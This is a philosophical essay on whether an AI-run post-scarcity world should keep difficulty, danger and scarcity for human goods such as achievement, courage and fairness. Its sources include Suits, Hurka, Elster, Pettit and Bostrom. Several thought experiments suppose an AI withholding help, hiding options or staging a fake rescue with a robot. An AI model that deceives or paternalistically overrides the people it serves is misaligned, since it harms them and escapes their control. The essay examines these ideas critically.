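Utopians wouldn't have to invent all their games. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions, discussing a critique of Suits by Christopher Yorke, distinguishes games that people design as games from tasks that become games once machines can do them. A carpenter who builds a house by hand in Utopia is playing, even if the work is the same as it would be for a carpenter who needed the house. So an AI system can turn people's work into a game without interfering in it, just by becoming able to do it. Yorke doubts that any games we can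 imagine would prevent boredom forever, because people would eventually solve or master them. The blog replies that people could move from one game to the next, and that a game may stay hard for humans long after a machine has solved it.

In the book's closing passage, which Mitchell quotes in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, the Utopians come to think that their lives are scarcely worth living if they are merely games, and that houses built by people are more valuable than houses built by computers. They persuade others, and eventually they ban the computers. Later, everyone believes that carpentry and science are vital tasks, and games go back to filling the time between serious activities. The book opens with a related dream, in which the Grasshopper convinces people that they have been playing games all their lives without knowing it. Each person ceases to exist once convinced.

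Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020), an article on the work of Deborah Vossen, describes this as a choice between delusion and oblivion. Vossen thinks the experience of being "in the zone" could offer a way out by giving Utopians a meaningful life. Mitchell reads the ending less as a prediction than as a comment on how people distinguish work from play and how easily they could change that distinction.

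The ending is fictional, so it can't show how real people would react. The Utopians' complaint is that it doesn't matter whether the house gets built. They already have as much difficulty as they want, and none of them asks for harder carpentry.

### Hurka and Bradford on the worth of difficulty

Hurka thinks a life of games has worth but lacks something important. Process value is the worth of doing something difficult, and product value is the worth of what doing it brings about. To show that games have process value, he has to show that difficulty can be good even when the goal is trivial.

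Hurka has two arguments. One is that people regard achievement as good, and difficulty is most of what makes something an achievement. Tying a shoelace isn't an achievement unless a disability makes it hard, and building a successful business is a greater one than making a single sale. The other starts from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that can give people the pleasure of any activity. People on the machine may believe they are climbing Everest, but they aren't. He infers that it is good to be connected to reality, both by knowing what the world is like and by making it fit one's goals.

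He illustrates the value of achievement with a simple count. Each goal that a person achieves, other than by luck, is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated achievements are worth 7. If instead four small goals serve two larger ones, two each, and the larger ones serve one final goal, the small goals are still worth 1 each, but the larger ones are worth 3 each and the final goal is worth 7, for a total of 17. The total depends on how the goals fit together, not on whether the final one is useful to anybody. But if the person fails to achieve the final goal, only the other six count, and the total drops to 10.

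People who enjoy the challenge gain a further good. Hurka holds that if a thing is good, it is also good to love it for what makes it good. So a golfer who accepts the rules because they make golf hard gains both the good of doing something difficult and the good of loving the difficulty, while a professional who plays only for the prize money gains just the first. Since nobody in Utopia needs prize money, everyone who plays there would gain both.

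Utopians can't achieve results that matter. Hurka borrows Derek Parfit's example of a person who spends a lifetime working to preserve Venice. He thinks the work was better if Venice survives because of it than if Venice is destroyed. Similarly, people in Utopia could go through every procedure of farming or medicine as a game, but if a button already produces food and cures diseases, their work would lack the worth that comes from feeding or curing anyone. Even so, he thinks such a world could be better on balance than any world in which people's work is useful. His view supports the claim that removing limits would destroy something valuable, but not the claim that the world would be much poorer as a result.

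Gwen Bradford, a former student of Hurka's, developed a fuller theory of achievement in a 2015 book. She defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product (Bradford, 2016, *Featured Philosop-her*). The product needn't be valuable. Paula Radcliffe's record-breaking marathon was an achievement, although crossing a finish line has no value in itself. The competence requirement excludes lottery wins, which are only luck (Philosophical Disquisitions, *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements*, 2017), but it doesn't exclude everything that involves luck. Bradford counts the development of penicillin as an achievement, although chance played a large part in it.

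Bradford uses "difficulty" to mean effort. She explains its worth through perfectionism, the theory that a good human life consists in exercising characteristic human capacities well. Perfectionists usually count reason among these capacities, and Bradford adds the will, which people exercise when they do something hard. According to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks exercising the two together is worth more than exercising them separately, so nobody can get the same value by spending the morning on something exhausting but mindless and the afternoon on something clever but easy. Like Hurka, she thinks a valuable product makes an achievement more valuable, but she argues in *The Value of Achievements* (2012) that the product's worth can't account for all of the achievement's value.

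### One swim, made twice

A hypothetical swimmer crosses a cold, ten-mile-wide strait twice. The first time, she swims for sport, although there is a ferry. The second time, a storm has sunk every boat, and she is carrying medicine to a patient on the far shore who will die without it. The cold, the tide and the distance are the same both times.

The two theories explain different parts of the difficulty. Hurka's theory covers the planning, since the swimmer has to catch the tide, pace herself and eat in the water. It accounts less well for the hours of simply keeping going. Hurka says he is unsure what purely physical difficulty is worth, and asks why people admire the brute strength of weightlifters but not the winners of pie-eating contests. Bradford's theory can count the hours of swimming on because they take will. But the two theories agree on how the swims compare.

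| What has value | The swim for sport | The swim with the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Doing something difficult | Present | Present |
| Loving the difficulty for its own sake | Present | Perhaps absent, since she would have taken a boat |
| The patient's recovery | Absent | Present |
| The extra worth of having saved someone | Absent | Present |

An AI system with a drone could deliver the medicine across the strait in ten minutes. If it does and she swims anyway, the patient recovers and she keeps everything in the left-hand column, but she hasn't saved anyone. A chosen limit, in this case her decision not to take a boat, is enough for process value.

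Designers might try to restore that by having the drone deliver the medicine only if she fails. If she succeeded, she would hand it over herself, and to people on the shore it would look like a rescue. But the patient would get the medicine whatever she did, just as Yudkowsky's worker would end up with a million dollars either way. She would still lack the good Hurka describes, that of producing good things that would not otherwise exist.

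The swim regains the extra worth of saving someone only if the system would let the patient die when the swimmer fails. Suppose the patient's recovery is worth 100 points, the swim 10, and saving someone another 5, and the swimmer completes the crossing nine times out of ten. If the drone delivers the medicine and she swims for sport, the average is 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 109. If the designers ground the drone, it is 0.9 × 115 = 103.5. Grounding the drone gives a higher average only if saving someone adds more than about 11 points, which is more than the whole swim is worth. Even then, the patient bears a one-in-ten risk of death for the swimmer's benefit.

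Lowering the stakes may not help. If the extra worth is always a fixed share of what the product is worth, as it might be on Hurka's view, then both sides of the comparison shrink together, and the result depends on how often people succeed. If they succeed 99 times in 100, the share has to exceed only about 1 percent. At nine times in ten it has to exceed about 11 percent, and at one in two, 100 percent. So designers lose the least by leaving useful work to people where people hardly ever fail. This rules out most feats but not all hard work, since a night nurse's shift, for example, takes great effort and usually goes well.

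### Objections to valuing difficulty

Suits remarks that outside games, putting needless obstacles in one's own way is plainly irrational. Bradford discusses this problem using the example of laundry. Washing clothes in a basin with a washboard is hard, so on her theory it is an achievement, yet nobody seems to have a reason to give up the washing machine. She replies that people do make choices like this, such as baking bread and brewing beer when they could easily get better elsewhere. She adds that most people use the machine because they have obligations and more valuable achievements to pursue.

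In a world where machines meet every need, much of this reply no longer applies. People would have few obligations competing for their time, so the main reason left not to use a washboard would be that something else, such as playing the violin, is a better use of effort. That may be reason enough for a person who is free to choose. But it wouldn't stop a system that assigned tasks and scored them by effort from giving people washboards, and then heavier clothes to wash so that the score went up.

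Hurka's way of counting would make a bad objective too, though he never proposes it as one. A chain of ten goals, each a means to the next, is worth 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55, and a chain of twenty is worth 210. A system could nearly quadruple the value of a swim by doubling the number of steps from ten to twenty, for instance by making the swimmer collect permits in a fixed order before she enters the water. Hurka suggests giving little value to repetitive goals, and says that good games are neither too hard nor too easy. Designers would have to write those conditions into the objective as well, and what counts as too hard depends on who is playing.

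Other critics doubt that effort is what matters. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a poet who writes superb short poems in bursts of inspiration, with little practice and no struggle. Bradford can say that the poems would have taken most writers great effort, but on her theory an achievement's value comes from the will a person actually exercises, and the poet exercised hardly any. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) concludes that she concentrates too much on one capacity. It counts any activity as an achievement if it fully exercises or expresses one or more of a range of human capacities. If that is right, a system that removes obstacles does less damage than the constraint-dependence argument supposes, because it may spoil achievements like running a marathon but would leave the poet's intact.

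Jonathan Gingerich argues in *Freedom and the Value of Games* (2018) that games are valuable for the experience of freedom they give players, as well as for their difficulty. Players have this experience partly because nobody has to play and partly because they can choose relatively freely within the game's world. This reverses part of the comparison between the two swims. Only the sporting swim has this kind of value, because the swimmer with the medicine had to go, while the one who crossed for sport could have stayed at home. For someone who puts freedom first, a chosen limit can be worth more than an unavoidable one.

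But it matters who chose the limit. If a system grounds its drone so that the swimmer will have something to do, she did not choose the limit and is no freer than she was after the storm. Gingerich's view therefore supports games and self-imposed rules much better than it supports withheld help. John Tasioulas's essay in *Games and the Good* also lends some support to this conclusion, since it holds that play is the main good in games and achievement is secondary. *Games and the Good Life* objects that both essays take too narrow a view of what makes games worth playing. If games have several sources of value, difficulty may still be one of them, but an objective that preserved only difficulty could preserve games that nobody would want to play.

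Another objection is that Suits's own definitions make games impossible in his Utopia. Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, trace the problem to his treatment of Smith, who takes the long way home. Smith has ruled out the quicker route, so he seems to fit the definition of a player, although intuitively he is just going for a walk. Suits answers that Smith isn't being inefficient, because efficiency means using as little as possible of a limited resource, and Smith may have all the time he wants. But a game needs rules that impose inefficiency, and nobody in Utopia can be inefficient because no resources there are limited.

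Suits might reply that games create their own scarcity. A card game has only fifty-two cards, however many exist in the world. Erspamer and Ridge respond by asking which goal the rules make people pursue inefficiently. If it is the prelusory goal, such as getting a ball into a hole, a Utopian computer can still achieve it instantly and without giving anything up, so nothing is scarce. If it is winning, following the rules is the only way to win, so the rules haven't excluded a more efficient way.

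Erspamer and Ridge favor a repair that Hurka proposed in 2019, which defines games by difficulty instead of inefficiency. On his version, players accept the rules because they value the challenge the rules create. A hole in one is hard in Utopia no matter how many balls and how much time people have, and Smith isn't playing a game if he walks for a change of scenery. A professional with no interest in the challenge still counts as a player, as long as enough other people accept the rules for its sake. This definition has trouble with games of chance and some children's games. Hurka answers that roulette is difficult in the sense that players are unlikely to win. For children's games, Erspamer and Ridge suggest that he could follow Suits, who denies that ring-around-the-rosie is a game.

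The repair helps the specification reply, because designers can then preserve achievement without keeping anyone short of anything. But difficulty then depends on the limits of human ability, and a strong system could remove those too. If it strengthened the swimmer until she could cross the strait easily, a rule against boats would not keep the swim hard. The rules would also have to cover what people may do to their own bodies, as the rules of many sports already do.

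### Scarcity kept up on purpose

Fair sharing, unlike achievement, requires a shortage. Some shortages will remain no matter what a system produces. A system could organize more races so that more people come first in something, but it couldn't give everyone first place in the same race. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that once people have enough food and shelter, they may pursue status just as urgently, because they may always be able to find new kinds of scarcity.

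A particular person's attention stays scarce as well. A system could build a perfect likeness of a man's sister, but if he wants an evening with his sister, the likeness can't give him one. She still has to divide her evenings among the people who want them, and she can do it fairly or unfairly.

Some products are scarce for the same reason. A letter from a friend is worth having partly because the friend wrote it, and a machine can't supply that, even if the Utopians were wrong to think that a handmade house keeps out more rain. In such cases, people can make something that would not otherwise exist, and no designer has to withhold anything or put anyone at risk.

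Goods that are scarce by design are harder to defend, because somebody has to go without. If designers deliberately build a mountain hut with ten beds and twelve climbers arrive, two climbers will sleep on the floor. A card player who is short of aces also goes without, but the player agreed to the game, and the shortage doesn't affect the player's needs outside it.

Designers can't avoid the problem by limiting only less important goods. People who share their last water fairly do something admirable because each of them badly needs it. A shortage of window seats makes almost nobody suffer, but sharing the seats fairly isn't much of an accomplishment. The shortages that do the least harm therefore also preserve the least value. G. E. Moore noticed a similar problem with compassion, in a passage that Hurka cites. He thought compassion for real pain was a greater good than compassion for imaginary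 pain, but concluded that the best possible world could not contain it, because somebody would have to be in pain.

A defender could still say that the climbers in the hut practice justice. Their shortage is the moderate kind that Hume thought justice needs, since they have ten beds and cannot get more that night, and a rule about taking turns keeps them from quarreling. The rule is equally useful to them whatever caused the shortage. People already apply standards of fairness to shortages that somebody created, such as the limited number of places in a marathon.

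The answer changes if we consider the whole arrangement and not just the climbers. On Hume's view, the rule about taking turns has merit only because it is useful, and it is useful because the designers provided too few beds so that people would need it. Two more beds would prevent the quarrels just as well and leave nobody on the floor. By Hume's standard, the climbers are right to follow the rule, but the designers have no reason to make them need it.

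To justify the shortage, the designers would have to give up Hume's account and say that fairness is good in itself. They could appeal to Hurka's principle about loving good things. If it is good for each climber to get some sleep, it is also good for the others to want that and act on it. But people can care about each other's share of a sister's evenings, or of the turns in a game, without anyone creating a shortage. The climbers on the floor would also have a complaint against whoever decided on ten beds. Even if the other climbers treated them fairly, that person left them without a bed for the sake of other people's virtue.

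That complaint is weaker if all twelve knew about the ten beds and chose the hut because of them. The shortage is then close to a rule of a game. Suits writes that Utopia has no room for morality, but a few pages later he allows that morality might survive as sportsmanship. A shortage everyone has agreed to could preserve morality in that form, provided nobody in the hut is ill and really needs a bed.

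## The theory of self-binding: whether a limit that can be lifted still counts

Suppose the twelve climbers in the ten-bed hut can have two more beds whenever anybody asks, and they have agreed not to ask. The shortage lasts only as long as everybody prefers it to the beds. If someone on the floor gets cold and asks, it ends. Similarly, a climber who has told the system not to lift her stays on the wall because she would rather climb, and nothing keeps her there once she stops wanting to. A critic can say that a limit people can lift at will is only one of their preferences, and that a system with no limits in its objective, which gave people whatever they asked for, would serve them just as well.

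The critic's target is the exit option, a way of escaping a limit that stays available while a person lives under it.

### Hobbes and the promise to oneself

In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that a sovereign is not subject to the civil laws. Because the sovereign can repeal any law that becomes troublesome, Hobbes concludes that he was never bound by it. Hobbes then extends the point to everyone, arguing that whoever can bind can also release, so "he that is bound to himself only is not bound".

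Philosophers now discuss the same argument in connection with promises to oneself. If Ana owes Ben five dollars, she has to pay unless Ben releases her, but if she owes herself five dollars, she can release herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* explains that Marcus Singer turned this into an argument with three premises in 1959. The premises are that a duty to someone gives that person a right, that anyone with a right can give it up and so release the other person, and that nobody can release themselves from a duty. If all three are true, nobody has duties to themselves. Singer thought a person who promises herself something is only expressing determination.

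G. A. Cohen replied that a lawmaker who can repeal a law is still bound by it until he does. Connie Rosati made the same point about promises to oneself, arguing that a debtor still owes a debt even though the lender could forgive it at any moment. But a debtor has to wait for the lender to act, whereas someone who breaks a promise to herself may release herself by breaking it. Muñoz argues in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* that self-release is possible, and in later work he accepts that choosing to do what the duty forbids also counts as consenting to it. The duty therefore disappears just when it would have made a difference. Paul Schofield compares a person with such duties to a detainee who has the keys to her own handcuffs.

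Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, denies that people can always release themselves from duties they owe to themselves. Schaab draws partly on Yuliya Kanygina, who holds that people release themselves only when they act on their considered commitments. On this view, a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado has not released himself from his duty not to harm himself, but a senior scientist who does the same after weighing the risk against the possible discovery has. On Schaab's own account, people owe some duties to themselves in a particular role and can waive them only in that role. Someone who owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper can't waive that duty because he feels like playing video games.

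Schaab supports this with a series of cases. A person wants to play games today but in two months will wish he had worked on his paper. Schofield agrees that the future self can make a demand that binds the present one. Schaab then imagines the future self waiving the demand, first by travelling back in time and then by telepathy. In the last case, one person holds both points of view at once, as a gamer and as a philosopher. Schaab argues that the duty binds in every case, because the release always has to come from the right point of view. The last step is the least secure, because a tired climber can sincerely tell herself that the mountaineer in her thinks it's time to stop, whereas a gamer can't impersonate his future self.

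Even if Schaab is right, the argument applies better to promises than to physical limits such as cliffs. Schaab says that a duty isn't much like a pair of handcuffs, since a duty works by giving people reasons and nobody can reason with handcuffs. A cliff is like the handcuffs. A climber who has promised herself not to call for a lift may wrong herself by calling, but help is still available while she keeps the promise. Her promise can preserve whatever is good about sticking to a commitment, and if she keeps it, she makes the climb at its full difficulty. But the climb is less dangerous than it would be if nobody could come.

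### Ulysses and the artists

The political theorist Jon Elster has written two books about why people limit their own choices, and both take their titles from Ulysses. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he asks to be let go. He doesn't rely on a promise to himself because he expects to change his mind. He is bound by Hobbes's test because other people control the rope. Elster also describes gentler methods, such as making an option more expensive, delaying access to it, or avoiding finding out that it exists. For the climber, these might be a steep fee for the lift, a two-day wait, or a system that never mentions lifts.

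Ulysses accepts a limit to avoid a mistake he foresees. Artists often accept limits because they work better with them, and Elster treats this as a separate reason for self-binding. *Creating with Constraints* (Hasegawa, 2022) repeats one of Elster's examples. The first filmmakers shot in black and white because they had no other film. Once color film existed, directors who shot in black and white chose a limit that the technology had once imposed.

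Smith (2024), in *Artistic Freedom Realised*, gives musical examples of both imposed and self-chosen limits. Count Basie had to fit his recordings onto one side of a 78 rpm record, about three minutes, and the critic Geoffrey O'Brien doubts they would otherwise have been so wonderfully compressed. Peter Gabriel chose to give up cymbals on his third album, kept the rule for the fourth, and dropped it on the fifth. Elster thinks artists normally choose constraints, make choices within them, and sometimes go back and revise the constraints. So an artist who abandons a rule halfway through may be showing good judgment, whereas Ulysses would have drowned if his crew had untied him when he asked. Smith concludes that artists do best somewhere between having too many options and having too few.

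These cases support the specification reply, because limits that the artists could have lifted improved their work. But they mostly concern product value. A record made without cymbals is just as good if the drummer had a set in the next room. Danger is different, because a rescue team in the next valley changes the danger a climber faces even if she never sees the team. The art cases also show that a limit can be worth more because it was chosen. Audiences today can infer a good deal about a director's intentions from the lack of color in a film, whereas audiences in the 1940s could infer little because most films were in black and white.

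### The corridor and the radio

In *Harmful Options* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a computer game in which each level has a long, difficult route to the end and a corridor that bypasses all the enemies. The corridor is always visible out of the corner of the player's eye, and it supplies the items and experience the player would have earned by fighting. Yudkowsky thinks the game would be less fun even for someone who never took the corridor, and he suggests a story about a devil who makes a man miserable only by offering him wishes that he always refuses.

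Yudkowsky himself sets out the standard reply, which is that an extra option can't hurt an ideally rational agent. If someone offers her something worse than what she is already choosing, she can turn it down. He accepts this but says people aren't ideal agents, because considering options takes effort and refusing them takes willpower. A diner who picks one of fourteen desserts, for example, has to refuse the other thirteen.

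The evidence for his view is mixed. He recalls an experiment in which people who turned down a cookie did worse on later mental tests, but 23 laboratories that tried to reproduce the general effect in 2016 found almost no effect. A commenter on his essay cites research that found no significant tendency for people to be less satisfied when they have more options. Two other commenters describe games with something like the corridor. One says that *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* was spoiled by ventilation shafts that let players bypass nearly every obstacle. The other finds *Skyrim* more satisfying on a hard setting, but is tempted to turn the difficulty down after each bad fight. Experiments on reversible choices test the idea more directly.

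Whatever the size of the effect, an objective can include it. In 2001 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a way to score a whole menu of options instead of just the option a person picks. Each option *x* gets a number *u*(*x*) for how good it is on calm reflection and another, *v*(*x*), for how tempting it is. The person picks whatever has the highest total of the two, and the value of the menu is that total minus the *v* of the most tempting option available:

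value of menu = max(*u* + *v*) − max(*v*)

Suppose climbing has a *u* of 10 and a *v* of 0, and taking the lift has a *u* of 4 and a *v* of 3. With no lift, the menu is worth 10. With a lift, she still climbs, because 10 + 0 is more than 4 + 3, but resisting the temptation lowers the menu's value to 10 − 3 = 7. If the lift's *v* rises to 8, she takes it, because 4 + 8 is more than 10, and the menu is worth 12 − 8 = 4. A system that maximized this score would have a reason to hide the lift from her even on days when she would have refused it.

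In this formula all the harm comes from temptation, so an exit option does no harm to a climber who isn't tempted to use it. But the option can also change what she is doing, and the argument about ideal agents assumes that it doesn't. If someone puts a working radio in her pack, she can no longer choose to climb beyond the reach of help. She can throw the radio away, but she is still within reach if the system would hear her shout. The argument therefore holds only for goods that an unused exit doesn't change. A hard puzzle is one of these for a player who isn't tempted, but the danger of a climb is not, however rational the climber is, unless there is somewhere the system can't or won't come.

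Yudkowsky takes a higher-stakes example from John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which superintelligent machines carry out any peaceful request, including a request to rewrite one's own mind. If an adult makes a disastrous change, nobody may force a cure on him. Yudkowsky objects that people in such a world would have to be strong at every moment of very long lives. As a partial remedy, people in the novel can sign a contract letting a guardian use force to keep them from addictions and harmful changes to their own minds. Someone who is strong long enough to sign therefore gets some protection afterward.

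Yudkowsky's own remedy is to make dangerous self-modification difficult. The system wouldn't forbid people to rewrite their minds, but it wouldn't help them either, and the more dangerous the change, the more of the work they would have to do themselves. For some changes they would have to learn neuroscience. For the most dangerous they might have to discover it, because the system would keep textbooks out of circulation. He compares this to gravity, which keeps people from floating into space, although those who study and work hard enough can build a spaceship.

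This is a good answer to Hobbes, whose argument is about limits that people can lift at will. A limit that takes ten years of study to lift isn't one of those, and a person who is only tired or upset won't finish the study. Schaab similarly argues that self-release is harder than it looks. But effort is an unreliable sign of good judgment, since someone clever enough to work out how to rewrite her mind may still rewrite it badly. A ban on textbooks would also obstruct everyone who wanted to cure a brain disease. And the method suits slow decisions rather than emergencies, such as a climber's slip, when help is possible only within seconds.

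### Who holds the key

Ulysses would cut himself loose if he had a knife, so somebody else has to decide whether to untie him. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay with the same title as Elster's second book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who told them to keep him tied up or the one now ordering them to let him go.

In a passage that Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound*, Spinoza praises Ulysses for thanking his comrades after they refused to untie him. He adds that kings do something similar when they tell their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks established law. The crew can safely overrule Ulysses during the Sirens' song because the song ends, and afterward he again wants what he wanted before it.

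A climber who swore off rescue but calls for it in a storm may be different. She isn't enchanted, and she knows more about the weather than she did in the valley. By Kanygina's standard, her later decision may even be the better one if the earlier one was bravado. If her friends refuse to come and she dies, she will never be able to approve of their refusal or object to it.

Friends and neighbors who hold the key also have purposes of their own. Elster once thought of constitutions as a way for a people to bind itself, but he says in the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip changed his mind: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." He finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. If a mountain valley votes 60 to 40 to do without rescue,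 the sixty bind the other forty as well as themselves. Children born there later will live under the limit without having voted on it.

An AI system would hold a person to her limits more firmly than she or her friends would, because it doesn't get tired and designers could make it unresponsive to pleading. It might also judge better than they do. Yudkowsky says he is ready to accept that a benevolent superintelligence may not offer certain choices, since people who can't trust their own decisions may also be bad at knowing when to trust them.

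Limiting people's choices for their own good is paternalism, and the usual defense of it fits parents better than machines. A commenter on *Harmful Options* argues that adults are very rarely justified in taking choices away from other adults who haven't chosen to trust them. The commenter makes an exception for parents because they know far more than their children and have strong motives to care for them, and because people have observed parenting for a very long time. A superintelligence might know more than people and care about them, but nobody has long experience of living under one.

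Philip Pettit's theory of freedom raises a further problem. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the slave does as he likes only with the master's permission. Pettit calls this domination, which means being exposed to someone's uncontrolled power to interfere. Elsewhere he says that open doors aren't enough for freedom if a person depends on a doorkeeper's goodwill. An AI that decides when to release people from their limits is such a doorkeeper, even if it grants every request.

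In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit describes someone who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard, asking him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over sooner, he obstructs the drinker but doesn't dominate him, because the drinker set the terms and can end the arrangement by giving a day's notice. A climber could make the same kind of agreement with an AI system about lifts. A system that set the terms itself, or could change them without her consent, would dominate her.

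The system would dominate the climber just as much if it helped her. Someone who climbs carelessly because the system catches everyone depends on it to keep catching them. Domination is therefore an objection to any powerful system that people don't control, including one that removes limits, so it can't count only against the specification reply.

Pettit's view helps explain why an unavoidable limit might be better than a chosen one. He thinks natural obstacles limit what people can do but don't put them under anyone's will. If no one can make a cliff safe, nobody has decided that it should be dangerous. Once a system can make it safe, a climber who falls does so partly because of what the system decided. Pettit's test for laws could apply here. Citizens who share control of the government equally can regard a decision that goes against them as tough luck, not as the work of a hostile will.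 A public rule about which cliffs get rescue might pass this test if climbers had a real say in it, but it would fail if the system could rewrite the rule overnight.

### A death that can always wait

Scheffler's argument that people need limited time to set priorities is a hard test for these ideas. Suppose a system can keep anyone alive indefinitely. To preserve the pressure of a finite life, it gives each person a date of death a hundred years away but lets them postpone it.

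Suppose having a set date for her death makes a woman live with more purpose, which is worth 50 points to her over the century, and each additional year of life is worth 1 point. By the last evening, she has already had any benefit from the deadline. Postponing it by a year gains her a point and loses her nothing, so she postpones it, and does so again a year later. She could have predicted this at twenty, in which case the deadline put no pressure on her and she never got the 50 points. The bonus for unguarded climbs failed in the same way with a system that reconsiders after a slip.

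A notice period doesn't solve the problem. Pettit's drinker benefits from a day's delay because his craving will probably have passed by then, but the wish to stay alive usually lasts. If the system required ten years' notice, people who wanted to live past the limit would give notice early enough, and only those who forgot would die because of the rule.

The remaining choice is to give control of the limit to someone who will refuse to lift it. Her friends would have to turn down a healthy person who was begging to live. The system could refuse without difficulty, but it would be ending the life of someone who no longer agreed to die, on the authority of what she had said a century before. She would also spend that century knowing that her life depended on a system that would ignore her objections. The designers have no good middle course, because a limit she can always lift gives her no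 reason to hurry, while enforcing one she can't lift amounts to executing her.

Lesser deadlines don't have this problem, because missing them does less harm. A passenger who misses the last ferry of the day may regret it, but she survives. If Ferrero is right that having priorities requires only that some choices rule out others, deadlines like this one could play the role that Scheffler assigns to death, and the system could let people live.

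### Goods that nobody can aim at

A deeper objection to putting limits into an objective would apply even if everyone agreed about the key. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster describes "states that are essentially by-products", which people can reach only while trying to do something else, because trying to reach them gets in the way. An insomniac who concentrates on falling asleep stays awake. Someone who tries hard to behave naturally looks stiff, and obvious attempts to impress people usually fail.

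One of Elster's examples comes from Tocqueville, who said he didn't know whether juries were any use to the people on trial but was sure that serving on them was good for the jurors. Elster points out that the jurors benefit only if they think they are there to reach the right verdict. If a computer settled every case and the courts kept juries to educate the jurors, jurors who knew this would learn much less. The critic can say the same about an AI that keeps a cliff dangerous in order to produce courage.

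Part of the answer is that the system and the climber are different agents. Friends can throw a woman a surprise party that she couldn't throw for herself. Similarly, the system can aim at courage while the climber thinks only about the next hold, because courage is a by-product that requires only her attention to the hold. Learning about the system's aim becomes a problem if it changes her own reasons, as it did for the jurors. Not every aim has this effect. Golfers know that somebody designed the course to be difficult, and they play it anyway.

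A 1986 paper by Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan gives another part of the answer. Consequentialism holds that the right option is the one with the best consequences, so it seems to tell people to calculate the consequences of everything they do. Pettit and Brennan point out that some benefits, which they call "calculatively elusive", are lost when people calculate. For example, a man might work out every evening whether visiting a sick friend would do more good than anything else he could do. He might visit as often as somebody who simply goes, but the friend could never count on him. If being dependable does more good over the years than the calculations would, then by his own standard he should commit himself to going and stop calculating. Pettit and Brennan call this "restrictive consequentialism". The consequences still justify the commitment, but the man no longer calculates them before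 each visit.

Designers could apply the same idea to an AI. The system would compare policies once, adopt a rule such as leaving climbers alone above a certain height, and then follow it without checking whether each climb was an exception. Climbers would face a settled rule instead of a new decision on each climb about whether to save them. The bonus for unguarded climbs needed this kind of system.

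Hobbes's objection then applies to the system. If it can go back to calculating at any time, its rule doesn't bind it. Designers may be able to prevent this in a way that a person can't easily manage for herself, by giving the system no way to observe anything above the chosen height. It would then never learn of a particular fall in time to reconsider. This is more like the wax in the rowers' ears than the rope that held Ulysses, because the system has nothing to resist. But a hundred people trapped up there by an eruption would get no help either. If the designers add an exception for emergencies, the system has to watch for them, so it will also see the climbers.

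The two objections reach different goods.

| Good | If people can lift the limit at will | If they know that a system keeps the limit for the sake of the good |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Survives if they leave the limit in place, though temptation may spoil the fun | Mostly survives, as in golf |
| Courage | Loses most of the danger it needs | Survives if the danger is real and the climber has her own reason to face it |
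| Fair sharing | Survives as sportsmanship | Survives among those who agreed to the shortage |
| Priorities | Lose the pressure of a death date, but not of choices that rule out others | Survive, since a deadline works whatever its purpose |
| Being needed | Ends as soon as the person in need can get help elsewhere | Suffers badly |

Being needed fares worst because it depends on nobody else being able to help. Suppose a climber ropes down to rescue her stranded partner and learns afterward that the system could have reached him sooner but held back so that she could do it. He really was stranded, and she really did get him down, but she went because she thought he had nobody else. Restrictive consequentialism can make the system's restraint more dependable, but it can't make her the only one who could have helped. Her partner has a stronger complaint than she does, since he was left on the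 ledge without being asked.

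## Thought experiments: real danger, staged danger and danger believed to be real

A system could spare the stranded partner by lifting him off the ledge before dawn and leaving a lifelike robot in his place. The climber would rope down in the same wind, just as frightened, and haul up what she thought was her friend while he slept in a warm bed. She would probably be furious if she found out, but it is hard to say exactly what she would have lost, since she did everything she would have done in a real rescue.

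Philosophers and theologians have invented many such cases. They differ mainly in whether anyone can get hurt and whether the people involved know if the danger is real.

| | People know how things stand | People are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can get hurt | An unguarded climb, at the cost of injuries and deaths that the system could have prevented | A climb that people wrongly think is guarded, at the cost of both deaths and deception |
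| Nobody can get hurt | A climb above a net, at the cost of making failure trivial | A secretly guarded climb, at the cost of deception |

Hardly anyone would defend an unguarded climb that people believe is guarded. A climber who trusts a net that isn't there shows no courage, and she can still die. In Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985), a boy wins a battle he believes is simulated, then learns that it was real and that he has wiped out a species. Each of the other three arrangements has some merit.

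### Artificial purpose

A climb above a net is an example of what Nick Bostrom calls artificial purpose. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" in which AI has gone well and nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. This condition, which he calls "post-instrumental", goes well beyond the loss of jobs. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) mentions nanobots that would exercise people's bodies while they slept and brain editing that would replace study, so even self-improvement would take no effort.

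In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. He suggests that people could replace some of that structure by adopting arbitrary goals, to have something to strive for. Like Suits, he uses golf as an example and makes the limits on the means part of the goal.

This is a small-scale version of the specification reply, except that the limit is part of the golfer's goal rather than the system's. The system only has to not interfere when a golfer asks it not to, so it doesn't need a theory of which limits are good for people.

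Bostrom expects people to object that artificial purposes are fake, because nobody needs the ball to be in the hole. The Independent reports that artificial purpose is only one of his five "rings of defence" against futility. Another is "sociocultural entanglement", which includes caring for a loved one or making a gift by hand.

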